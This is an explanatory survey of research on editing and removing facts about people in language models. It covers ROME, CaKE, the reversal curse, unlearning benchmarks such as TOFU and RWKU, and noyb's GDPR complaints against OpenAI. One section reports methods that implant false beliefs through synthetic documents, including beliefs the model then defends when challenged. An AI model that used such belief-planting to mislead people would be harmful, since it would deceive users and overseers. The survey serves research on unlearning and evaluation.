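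They copied the vector for one token at one layer into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe whatever the vector represents. If the model then described John Lennon, they concluded that the vector encoded him. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the method first detected Lennon, or his equivalent in other questions, at the last token of "the performer of Imagine" at about layer 9, on average. It first detected the final answer at the last token of the prompt at about layer 14. These averages include only cases where the model answered the question correctly and the method detected the answer.

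This order explains how an edit can miss the second lookup. Suppose an editor uses ROME to give Lennon a different wife by changing layer 5 of Llama 3 8B. In "The spouse of John Lennon is", the key at his name in layer 5 matches the one used for the edit, so the layer returns the new value. The question about "Imagine" never mentions his name, so the model works out who he is several layers after the edit and looks up his wife in later layers, whose weights the edit did not change. It may then answer "Yoko Ono", although the edit succeeded on the direct question.

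In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by comparing ROME with WISE, a method that adds new weights in a late layer. They edited either the first or the second fact needed to answer a two-step question. The table gives the percentage of questions the edited models answered correctly.

| Method | Layer | Model | Edited fact needed first (%) | Edited fact needed second (%) |
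|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Early | Llama 3 8B | 16.7 | 7.8 |
| ROME | Early | Qwen2.5 7B | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| WISE | Late | Llama 3 8B | 49.9 | 67.4 |
| WISE | Late | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 | 33.6 |

As the explanation predicts, ROME did better when the model needed the edited fact first, and WISE did better when the model needed it second. But ROME did badly in both cases, so depth can't be the only problem. Yao and colleagues describe an edit that changed the baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom. Asked for the capital of his country, the model edited with MEMIT answered "Moscow", and the one edited with AlphaEdit answered "Birmingham". Both edits removed the old answer, Washington, but neither model could get from the new country to its capital, London.

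Some of this weakness exists before any edit, because models often know both facts and still fail to combine them. In one group of such failures in Llama 3 8B, Yao and colleagues detected the intermediate answer at the end of the prompt in only 17.7% of cases, compared with 67.8% when the model succeeded. When it did appear, it was at about layer 21 instead of layer 13, which may leave too few layers for the second lookup.

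Biran and colleagues tested that idea by copying vectors from later layers back into earlier ones and running the rest of the model again. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token. The result shows that the models often had the knowledge they needed, but the method isn't a practical repair, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked. RippleEdits filters out questions that depend on facts a model lacks, but this would not remove questions where the model knew the facts and was already unable to combine them before editing.

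Yao and colleagues' own editing method, also called CaKE, trains a model to use the new fact at several depths. If an edit makes someone a Japanese citizen, one training question asks which page of a book mentions the person's country, given that Japan appears on page 6 and China on page 72. On MQuAKE's questions with invented facts, Llama 3 8B reached 57.3% accuracy with CaKE, compared with 17.6% with ROME and 27.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. ROME did almost as well as CaKE on the single facts behind those questions, with 86.8% against 90.6%.

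These scores are approximate because the benchmark contains the faulty questions described earlier, but a gap this large suggests that a model can use a new fact in a chain of reasoning if the training requires it. The side effects are less clear. CaKE barely changed scores on general tests such as MMLU (63.0%, against 63.8% before editing), but those tests do not cover the edited person's other facts, which are most at risk.

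A model may also hold a real extra copy of a fact. Before their main experiments, Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer with part of the question missing. This excluded about 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model. In some cases the model was probably guessing a popular name. In others, it may have linked the two ends of the chain directly, so that "The spouse of Imagine is" leads to Yoko Ono without Lennon. An edit to Lennon's marriage would probably leave that link unchanged, and the edit would then fail to propagate because of how the model stores its knowledge.

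### Knowing a celebrity's mother but not her son

The clearest example of separate storage concerns parents and children. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 child-parent pairs. They then gave it the parent's name from each pair and asked for the child. GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it did not name him when asked who her son is. It identified the child in only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Since GPT-4 had already named the parent in every pair, it could answer the question in only one direction for about two thirds of them.

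That test has some weaknesses, since the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid giving information about private individuals such as Pfeiffer. But the researchers found a similar gap in Llama 1 models that had no such training. They also ran a controlled version, training GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each set had 30 facts, each worded in 30 ways.

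The largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions when the training sentences put the description first, but for none when they put the name first. In the name-first case, the probability of the right name was no higher than that of a random name from the set. Larger models, more paraphrases and extra examples of facts stated in both directions did not help.

This changes how to read the logical generalisation results in RippleEdits. A model that had read "Prince's sibling is Nicholas Carminowe" many times in ordinary training might still fail to name Prince as Carminowe's sibling. An edit that failed in the same way would then be no worse than ordinary training in this respect, and the separation between the two directions would be a real property of the model's knowledge. A model can learn the two directions of a family link as separate facts, so changing one may not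 change the other.

The same models can reverse a fact given in their prompt, so they have the necessary logic, and the cause seems to be their training. Most language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, so a sentence that begins with Tom Cruise teaches the model to get from him to Pfeiffer but not from Pfeiffer to him. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which has a different training objective. On one reversal test, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models then recalled reversed facts much more easily. So how separately a model stores two facts about a family depends partly on its training.

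### Does a new job mean a new city?

A test can also record a mistake that the model did not make. Suppose that Claire Martin, an invented person, lives in Lyon and works for a bank there. An editor changes her employer in the model to a company in Toulouse, then asks the model where she lives. One benchmark might assume that people live near their work, so it would accept "Toulouse" and count "Lyon" as a failure to propagate the edit. Another might treat home and employer as independent, so it would accept "Lyon" and count "Toulouse" as collateral change.

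Neither rule is right, because the new job only makes a move more likely. Imagine that 70% of people who take a job in another city move there, 20% stay where they are, and 10% live somewhere else. A model that knew nothing more about Martin should give Toulouse a probability of 0.7 and Lyon 0.2. But suppose it also knows that she coaches a children's team in Lyon every week, and that 40% of the people who stay have a tie like this, compared with 2% of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she still lives in Lyon is then

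P(Lyon | coach) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.02) = 0.08 / 0.096 ≈ 0.83

Because one extra fact reverses the best answer, a researcher who doesn't know what else the model holds about Martin can't tell whether "Lyon" is an old answer that the edit missed or a sensible conclusion. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of background beliefs in their 2024 paper on belief revision. To their knowledge, no earlier work on editing had taken a model's background beliefs into account. They also note that an edit usually comes without context, whereas a person who heard about Martin's new job would probably also hear who said so, and perhaps whether she was moving.

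To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues created an artificial set of training sentences with names and relations from Wikidata. In this data, a person's place of study affects their probable occupation, and their birthplace affects their probable citizenship. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives an exact probability for each dependent fact after an edit, and the edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these. Unclear standards therefore can't explain all the failures, at least in a small artificial world.

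But the experiment does not show why the language model fell short. Hase and colleagues list three possible causes: the editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating the conflicting beliefs of the people who wrote its training text. They also doubt that a brief change to the weights could make the model revise its beliefs properly. Training on a fixed body of text teaches a model to predict words, but does not require it to work out what else must change when a fact changes.

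### Stating the fact in the prompt, or in thousands of documents

One way to separate the method from the model is to keep the model and the new fact the same and change only how the fact goes in. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a larger model than most editing studies use. They compared three methods:

- An in-context edit, for which they had another model write 20 persuasive prompts and kept the one that worked best.
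- AlphaEdit, for which they broke each fact and its supporting details into many single-sentence edits.
- Synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the false fact as true, and the researchers continue the model's training on them. They used 40,000 such documents for each fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The facts ranged from plausible, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022, to absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. For each fact, the researchers first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. This avoids part of the difficulty with Claire Martin, because the writer can decide whether she moved.

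They then tested how much the model's related beliefs had changed. For a false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Baking temperature matters to the budget because hotter ovens wear out sooner, though the question doesn't mention it. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the false fact or the true one.

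AlphaEdit did poorly on all these tests, often implanting one part or consequence of a fact without the rest. In-context edits and synthetic documents both changed answers several steps away from the implanted fact. In practical tasks such as the oven code, the models used the false fact most of the time, except when it was absurd. In one case, the false law of gravity changed the model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

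Of the two successful methods, training on documents was more robust when the model was challenged. When the researchers told the model that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles, the in-context edit lost much of its effect, which suggests that the old belief was still there. A model trained on documents changed its answers only slightly and often defended the false fact over four rounds of argument. Edits that inserted absurd facts were less robust. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text.

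*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined the two approaches by training a model on synthetic documents, each preceded by a statement of the fact in the prompt, so that the model would learn to accept facts it read there. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned the fact more easily when challenged than models trained directly on one fact.

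Since the model and the facts were the same, AlphaEdit's failure to propagate the facts must come largely from the method itself. But the comparison is not quite equal, because the documents follow a description that already includes some of the consequences, and 40,000 documents can teach a model many things that a list of short sentences cannot. Some of the apparent reasoning may therefore be recall. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents spread a fact much further than paraphrases of the description did, which is consistent with either reasoning or recall.

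Without precautions, a model trained on documents also tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. The ordinary web pages reduced this, as did a marker at the start of each synthetic document. The main tests measured how firmly the new fact took hold, not whether the model still recalled true facts about the same subject. After training on documents in which Dustin Johnson stayed away from LIV Golf, a model might also give different answers about his tournament wins or his teammates, and these results wouldn't show it.

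### If every method alters something it shouldn't

A critic could accept all of this and still argue that a model's facts about a person can't be separated from one another. Every editing method that researchers have tested closely has altered something unintended, whether it changes one layer, several layers or the whole model. If such different methods all have side effects, the simplest explanation may be that the facts are entangled.

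This is good evidence that nobody can yet change one fact about a person in a model's weights and rely on the rest staying the same. The evidence for entanglement is weaker, because the amount of damage depends so much on the method. In the comparison on Llama 3 8B described earlier, ROME lost about 28 points on the edited subject's other facts and DiKE lost about 10. Both methods started from the same stored knowledge, so about 18 of ROME's 28 points can't be an unavoidable result of how the model stores facts. Entanglement could make at most about 10 points of loss unavoidable in that test, and a better method might lose fewer.

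ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all write their changes at the last token of the subject's name, and DiKE starts from a MEMIT update, so their shared failures may come from that choice. SERAC leaves the model's weights alone but still gave worse answers about unrelated facts, so some collateral change has nothing to do with how the model stores its knowledge.

One edit that changed a fact about Prince, updated everything that depends on it and left the rest of the model intact would show that the fact is separable, but failed edits can't show that it is inseparable, because someone may find a better method. Failures across more varied methods do make separability less likely, but collateral change has not yet been tested across such a variety. Of the approaches here that change the weights, CaKE and synthetic documents improved propagation most, but neither has been thoroughly tested on the other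 facts about the person being edited.

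## Can everything about one person be removed while related people and general knowledge stay?

Researchers have not managed this yet. They can train a model to stop answering most questions about a famous person, and its score on a broad test of general knowledge often drops by less than a point. But in a test on real celebrities, its score on questions about related people typically drops by 10 to 20 points, and some of the apparent forgetting is the model refusing to answer.

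Removing a person is harder to define than editing a fact, because nobody can list everything a model has learned about Prince. Researchers call the attempt entity-level unlearning. They collect a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and often a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. The forget set covers only some of the facts about the person, so the method has to remove the others too, without removing facts about his sister or his home town.

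### How to train a model to forget

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to raise p(y | x), the probability that the model gives the correct answer y to a question x. Gradient ascent lowers that probability instead. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, is

L_GA = average of log p(y | x) over the forget set

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the model can always reduce this loss by getting worse, and training has no natural stopping point. If training runs too long, the model collapses and gives poor, uniform answers to every question.

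*Negative Preference Optimization* (NPO), the method of *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), slows this down. It comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected answer, which here is the fact to forget. Let r be the probability that the model now gives that answer, divided by the probability that it gave before unlearning. The loss is then

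L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β) over the forget set

where β is a positive number that the researchers choose. This loss can't fall below zero. Differentiating it shows that NPO pushes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent for each example, but multiplies the push by

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and the multiplier are both 1. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to about 0.18 once the answer has a tenth of its original probability, and to about 0.02 once it has a hundredth. NPO therefore makes only small further updates for facts that the model no longer gives. If β is close to zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

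A different approach trains the model to say "I don't know". The simplest version is ordinary training on the forget questions with a new answer:

L_IDK = −average of log p("I don't know" | x) over the forget set

The correct answer doesn't appear in this loss. Its probability falls only because the refusal's probability rises, and the training doesn't require the model to forget the fact. Another version uses DPO, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the correct answer as the rejected one.

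Any of these can be combined with ordinary training on the retain set, whose loss is

L_RT = −average of log p(y | x) over the retain set

With gradient ascent, the combination is called gradient difference.

### Authors who never existed

The cleanest test uses invented people. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 make up 200 authors from attributes such as birthplace and gender, and write 20 questions and answers about each one. They trained a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10%). Since no model could have read about these authors before, researchers can also train a second copy on only the remaining authors, which gives them a model that never learned about the missing ones. They can't realistically get such a model for a real person like Prince.

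TOFU asks how close the unlearned model comes to that second copy. For each question about a forgotten author, researchers compute a truth ratio:

R = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(reworded correct answer)^(1/length)

The exponents stop long answers from looking unlikely just because they are long. A low ratio means the model still favours the true answer. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the two models' ratios by finding the largest gap between their distributions. The p-value of this test is the forget quality, and *Negative Preference Optimization* treats anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

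A high p-value shows only that the test found no difference, and a test with fewer questions detects fewer differences. With the 40 questions about two authors, the gap between the distributions must reach about 0.30 for the p-value to drop below 0.05. With the 200 questions about ten authors, a gap of about 0.14 is enough. A model with the same flaw can therefore pass with 40 questions and fail with 200.

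Three further tests check what the model has kept, and they cover two of the scales of separability. Questions about the other invented authors and 100 questions about real authors test whether knowledge of one person can be removed while knowledge of other people stays. Another 117 questions about world facts test whether general knowledge stays. TOFU doesn't test the smallest scale, whether one fact can be removed while the same person's other facts stay, because it removes all 20 answers about an author together.

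*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B could forget 1% of the authors fairly easily, but that gradient ascent quickly damaged their other knowledge at 5% and 10%. According to *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), NPO lowered Llama 2 7B's combined score on the three retention tests by an average of 17%, while the paper's own method, ULD, lowered it by almost nothing. But ULD subtracts a helper model's output scores from the original model's, so the original weights still contain the information about the authors.

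TOFU also provides little evidence about related people. Its invented authors are not siblings, colleagues or rivals of one another, so forgetting one never requires a model to separate two people who share a fact. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) similarly points out that TOFU does not measure the "hard-retain" knowledge that the paper's own test covers.

### When the forget set has gaps

In TOFU's standard setup, the unlearning method receives every question about the author it has to remove, but a real request would more likely include only a name. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested how much this matters. They asked a Llama 2 7B model that had learned the TOFU authors to write questions about one of them, answer the questions, and check its own answers, until they had 20 question-answer pairs. They then compared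 unlearning on these pairs with unlearning on the original 20.

NPO with a retain loss reached a forget quality of 0.53 with the original pairs and only 0.09 with the model's own pairs, which didn't cover enough of what the model knew about the author. The model's pairs scored 0.31 on a measure of overlap with the original pairs, where 1 is complete overlap. Increasing the number of pairs to 40 raised the score only to 0.41 and took more than five times as many rounds of questioning.

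When Ma and colleagues swapped some of the model's pairs for original ones, forgetting improved for most methods, with no extra harm. Adding more of the model's own pairs also improved forgetting, but it reduced general ability for every method except preference optimisation towards refusal. So the methods mostly removed what the forget set mentioned, and the forgetting didn't spread far to the same person's other facts. In the Enron experiment, by contrast, unlisted details of other people faded along with the listed ones, but all the Enron questions had the same wording.

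Invented people may also be a poor model for real ones. Ma and colleagues compared removing invented authors, whom Llama 2 had learned about through extra training, with removing celebrities it had learned about in its main training. When they removed an invented author, three of the five methods damaged the model's knowledge of other invented authors more than its knowledge of general facts. When they removed a celebrity, its knowledge of other celebrities and of general facts changed in similar ways. TOFU may therefore overstate how much forgetting one person harms a model's knowledge of unrelated people.

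### Famous people and the facts around them

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) built *RWKU*, a test of unlearning that uses real people. From a ranking of the most famous people of all time, they took 200 of those with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and wrote 13,131 questions about them. Of these, 3,268 ask the model to fill in a blank, 2,879 are ordinary questions, and 6,984 test whether the unlearning can be bypassed, for example by asking in French, giving a hint, or reversing the question so that the person's name is the answer.

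Another 11,379 questions cover neighbour facts, which are closely related to the person but not simply facts about them. Jin and colleagues found these by following the links on the person's Wikipedia page. Once knowledge of Stephen King is removed from a model, it should no longer name the author of "The Shining", but should still name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. GPT-4 wrote the questions about each target, and the researchers kept those that Llama 3 8B could already answer.

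Jin and colleagues gave the unlearning methods only a person's name and a short description. The model generated texts about the person, which served as the forget set. They argue that nobody could find all the relevant training text in practice, and that giving private data back to a company could leak it again.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, averaged over 100 people. People were removed one at a time, and training could change all the weights. The first two columns give the share of the correct answer's wording that the model's answers contained. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words.

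| Method | Target person | Neighbours | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 | 65.7 | 53.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 64.9 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 64.8 | 41.2 |
| DPO towards invented facts | 41.9 | 55.2 | 64.1 | 25.8 |
| Training to refuse | 33.1 | 67.4 | 65.4 | 59.3 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 12.8 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 48.2 |

NPO lowered the model's score on neighbours by 18.1 points and on MMLU by 0.9. Gradient ascent lowered them by 11.7 and 0.8. Both methods lowered the neighbour score by about one point for every three points of forgetting, so gradient ascent seems to do less damage mostly because it makes the model forget less. Jin and colleagues found the same trade-off in every method they tried.

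The MMLU column may understate the damage to general knowledge. NPO's score on TriviaQA fell by 12 points, and the score of the DPO version, which rewards the model for making things up about the person, fell by more than half. MMLU is multiple choice, so a model's score may not drop even when it has become worse at producing facts.

Removing several people at once was harder. DPO and NPO no longer worked when Jin and colleagues tried to remove 10 to 50 people together, and gradient ascent began to collapse the model at 30. They also restricted training to four consecutive layers at a time, and found that changing the earliest layers removed the person more effectively without harming neighbours. Jin and colleagues suggest that those layers may hold more facts, or that the training may have distorted the meaning of words connected with the person. In the second case, the model may only have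 stopped recognising the name, and a question that reaches the facts another way could still retrieve them.

### More facts per person, and a better retain set

RWKU has about 65 questions for each person, including the trick ones. ELUDe, the dataset in *OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024), has nearly 800 for each of 20 people taken from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages. GPT-4o turned every paragraph of each person's page into as many questions and answers as it could, which produced 15,651 pairs. For each target, Choi and colleagues also chose 10 neighbours, people whose pages and the target's page link to each other. Some neighbours belong to several targets, so there are 144 in all, with 90,954 pairs.

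Unlearning this larger forget set badly damaged the models unless they also trained on a retain set. When Choi and colleagues used NPO alone on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MMLU fell from 68.1% to 36.3%, and the score for retained knowledge fell to zero. In RWKU, NPO left MMLU almost unchanged without a retain set. The models are nearly the same size, so the difference is probably due to how much they were trained to forget.

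With the retain loss added, NPO's MMLU score was 62.5%. Choi and colleagues' own method, Opt-Out, adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values:

L = L_NPO + L_RT + λ · SW(θ, θ₀)

Here θ is the current set of weights, θ₀ the original set, and λ the strength of the penalty. SW is a fast approximation to the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least total movement needed to turn one collection of values into another. Opt-Out scored 63.2% on MMLU and 87.8 for forgetting, against 82.6 for forgetting with NPO and the retain loss. Both methods scored 46.6 for retained knowledge, down from 51.2 before unlearning. The penalty improved forgetting but did not preserve more knowledge about the neighbours, and Opt-Out still sometimes produced gibberish. These scores are averages over five targets. The forgetting score is not TOFU's forget quality, which requires a copy of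 the model that never learned about the targets, and no such copy of Llama exists.

Even the best version lost about five points on MMLU, compared with less than one in RWKU. General knowledge may therefore survive the removal of about sixty facts about a person better than the removal of hundreds, although the extra training on the retain set could also have affected the score.

When Choi and colleagues used only general instructions as the retain set, the model forgot the target and did on general tests about as well as when they added questions about the neighbours, but it did much worse on the knowledge it was meant to keep. Adding those questions largely fixed this. However, the test questions were about the same 144 people as the training questions, because both came from one set of question-answer pairs. The result therefore shows that a model can keep its knowledge of people the researchers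 listed, but not what happened to its knowledge of the target's other acquaintances.

Similar people may not even be the best ones to list. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) sorts the retain sets in the literature into three types. For the Italian humanist Benedetto Varchi, a direct neighbour would be someone closely connected to him, and an indirect neighbour would be someone like Petrarch or Leonardo Bruni, who shared his field but may have had no link to him. The third type contains questions with the same form as the forget questions, whoever they are about. According to the review, earlier work found that performance fell most on this third type, which the review attributes to unlearning from question-and-answer pairs.

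The Enron results fit this pattern. If the pattern holds in general, a retain set for Varchi should include "Where was Marie Curie born?" as well as facts about other Renaissance historians.

### Editing a person to "Unknown"

Model editing offers another route. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, treat removal as an edit that changes every answer about a person to "Unknown". They take the person's facts from Wikidata, turn them into sentences, and have another model reword them. For each sentence they read the key at the last token of the person's name, keep the most informative keys, and look for a shift δ to the model's internal vector that makes "Unknown" the likely answer. Their method, CAE, adds a penalty so that the shifts agree with one another:

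penalty = λ × ‖(h + δ) − average of the earlier shifted vectors‖²

where h is the vector before the shift. A MEMIT-style formula then writes the shifts into the weights.

The shared subject key makes it hard to give one person several new facts, but it helps with removing everything about them, because one value is enough if every answer should be "Unknown".

On RWKU with Llama 3 8B, CAE cut the score on the target person from 79.6 to 15.9, lower than any of the training methods did. MMLU fell only from 65.7 to 65.4 and TriviaQA from 53.5 to 52.1, but the score on neighbours fell from 90.7 to 72.2, almost exactly as much as under NPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, where NPO also left TriviaQA nearly intact, CAE cut the target score from 67.9 to 19.8 and the neighbour score from 79.7 to 64.7. CAE did less well when a question used a synonym or an indirect description instead of the person's name, as one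 would expect from an edit that acts at the name.

Han and colleagues conclude that CAE best balances forgetting a person with preserving knowledge of their neighbours, but this depends on how one weighs the two goals. Their simplest summary weights them equally, and by that measure CAE came first among all the methods on the full set of 100 people. On a smaller set of ten, its neighbour score fell from 87.6 to 53.5. NPO with adversarial training, which makes the forgetting harder to undo, forgot slightly less but kept neighbours at 69.5, and it would have beaten CAE with equal weights.

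Better forget sets have not preserved knowledge about related people either. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from a name and question the model repeatedly to build a graph of what it tends to mention alongside the person. They use this graph to write forget questions whose answer is the person, such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014, and neighbour questions whose answer is someone else. With NPO on RWKU, these questions cut the target score from 67.8 to 33.0, while a forget set in RWKU's own style cut it only to 64.0. But the neighbour score also fell, from 69.0 to 40.4, so the model lost nearly as much about related people as about the target.

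The measured loss of general knowledge again depended on the test. The MMLU score fell from 42.4% to 41.2%, while the TriviaQA score fell from 40.6 to 16.6. Many trivia questions ask for a name, and training on the forget questions had taught the model not to give one, so this may be another case where the damage depends on the form of the question.

### Refusal that looks like forgetting

All these scores fall if a model declines to answer, whether or not it has lost the fact. RWKU shows this because it tests similar knowledge in two formats. The table gives Llama 3 8B's results in each format, and the last row comes from Han and colleagues.

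| Method | Target, fill in the blank | Target, questions | Neighbours, fill in the blank | Neighbours, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 95.6 | 85.3 |
| Training to refuse | 72.7 | 13.4 | 86.9 | 45.6 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 26.2 | 1.9 | 65.0 | 46.5 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 76.0 | 69.9 |
| CAE | 18.2 | 7.4 | 79.8 | 64.5 |

After training to refuse, the model answered few questions about the target but could still complete most of the sentences, so it had learned to refuse questions without losing the facts. Results on TOFU were similar. In Ma and colleagues' tests, preference optimisation towards "I don't know" cut the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.98 to 0.01. But the model's accuracy at picking the correct answer from a list that included false ones fell only from 65.5% to 51.5%, compared with a fall to 22.5% after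 gradient ascent.

Training the model to refuse nearly halved its score on questions about neighbours, but lowered their fill-in-the-blank score by only nine points. The weights therefore still held most of these facts, and the model had started refusing to give them. The instruction in the prompt didn't change the weights, yet it lowered the neighbours' overall score by 35 points. In Han and colleagues' runs on Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of instruction lowered the neighbour score from 79.7 to 19.4. A model told to forget Stephen King may also avoid questions about anything related to him, so these losses don't show whether the weights store King and his neighbours together.

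Caution is a less convincing explanation for NPO and CAE, since both lowered scores on the two neighbour formats by similar amounts. It could still account for some of the drop. CAE in particular trains the model towards the word "Unknown", and a neighbour question that mentions the target's name would trigger the edit.

Neither format shows whether the facts are gone from the weights. Jin and colleagues also measured how improbable texts about the target were under the model, since a model that had forgotten someone should assign such texts low probability. Under NPO this score rose from 226.7 to 278.9, but it also rose for unrelated texts, from 230.4 to 263.2, so much of the increase was not specific to the target. RWKU also doesn't test whether a little further training brings the facts back, as it did after most methods in the Enron experiment.

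### A wrong date of birth

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority about ChatGPT. The chatbot had repeatedly given a wrong birthday for a public figure, who told Fortune (2024) that he was Max Schrems, noyb's founder. EU law gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected or deleted, but according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused his request because it could not correct the data. The company said it could block data on certain prompts, such as those with his name, but only by blocking all the information about him.

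OpenAI was describing a filter on ChatGPT's output, which would leave the model unchanged. The filter would hide the true facts about Schrems along with the false one, and could also block questions about the EU court rulings that carry his name. By the standards of unlearning research, it would be the crudest kind of refusal. OpenAI did not claim to have tried an edit, so the case gives little evidence about whether a birthday is separable inside the model. Today's editing methods could probably change the answer to a direct question, but with the side effects on other facts about him that earlier sections describe.

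The complaint has moved slowly. According to noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that the matter was not for Austria alone, and the Irish Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The page still listed the case as pending 19 months after noyb filed it, with no ruling on whether OpenAI must be able to correct a single fact. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), noyb complains of a lack of enforcement by data protection authorities. In March 2026 the Court of Rome also annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's authority had imposed on OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

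noyb has since filed a second complaint, in Norway, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. As TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports, noyb asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after it gained the ability to search the web, but noyb says that the false information is still in the system.

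## Can a removed fact be worked out from what the model still knows?

A removed fact can often be worked out from other facts the model still knows. A model may stop naming a woman's child but still name her husband, and name the same man as the boy's father, so anyone who gets those two answers can work out that the boy is her child. To prevent this, a method has to remove other facts too, including some about other people. Some facts about a person therefore can't be fully separated from facts about others, however good the method is.

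Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with an invented family. The fact to remove is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. A general rule connects these facts:

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

If X is Camila, Y is Wyatt and Z is Xavier, the target fact can be deduced from the two remaining facts. Wu and colleagues call unlearning superficial if it removes only the target fact, and deep if nobody can deduce the target from the facts that remain.

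### Recall and accuracy in a small family

Let K be the set of facts that a model knows, and R a set of rules like the one above. The deductive closure, Ω(K, R), contains K and everything that follows from it when someone applies the rules repeatedly until they produce nothing new. A method that removes the set of facts U has deeply unlearned the target k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U is what remains of K without U. A method could meet this condition by removing everything, so a good one should remove as little as possible. A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal blocks every deduction of the target, but which would no longer do so if any one of them came back.

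Suppose a model knows ten facts: Camila's child is Wyatt, Wyatt's mother is Camila, Camila's husband is Xavier, Wyatt's father is Xavier, and the birthplace and job of each of the three people. Suppose also that the only rules are the one above and the rule that a person is the child of their mother. Deep unlearning of the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt then requires removing that fact, the fact about Wyatt's mother, and either the fact about Camila's husband or the fact about Wyatt's father. There are therefore two minimal sets of three facts each.

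Recall is the share of a minimal set U* that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of the facts outside that set that the model kept:

recall = |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

accuracy = |(K \ U*) \ U| / |K \ U*|

If a method removes three facts (the target, Wyatt's father and Xavier's job), it has removed two of the three facts in one minimal set, so its recall is 2/3. Six of the seven facts outside that set remain, so its accuracy is 6/7, or about 0.86. But the model still has the fact that Wyatt's mother is Camila, and the target follows from it in one step.

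Any recall below 1 means that someone can still deduce the target. If a method had blocked every deduction, the facts it removed would include a complete minimal set, and recall would be 1. One could find that set by putting back, one at a time, the facts that didn't need to be removed.

### One fact among a hundred people

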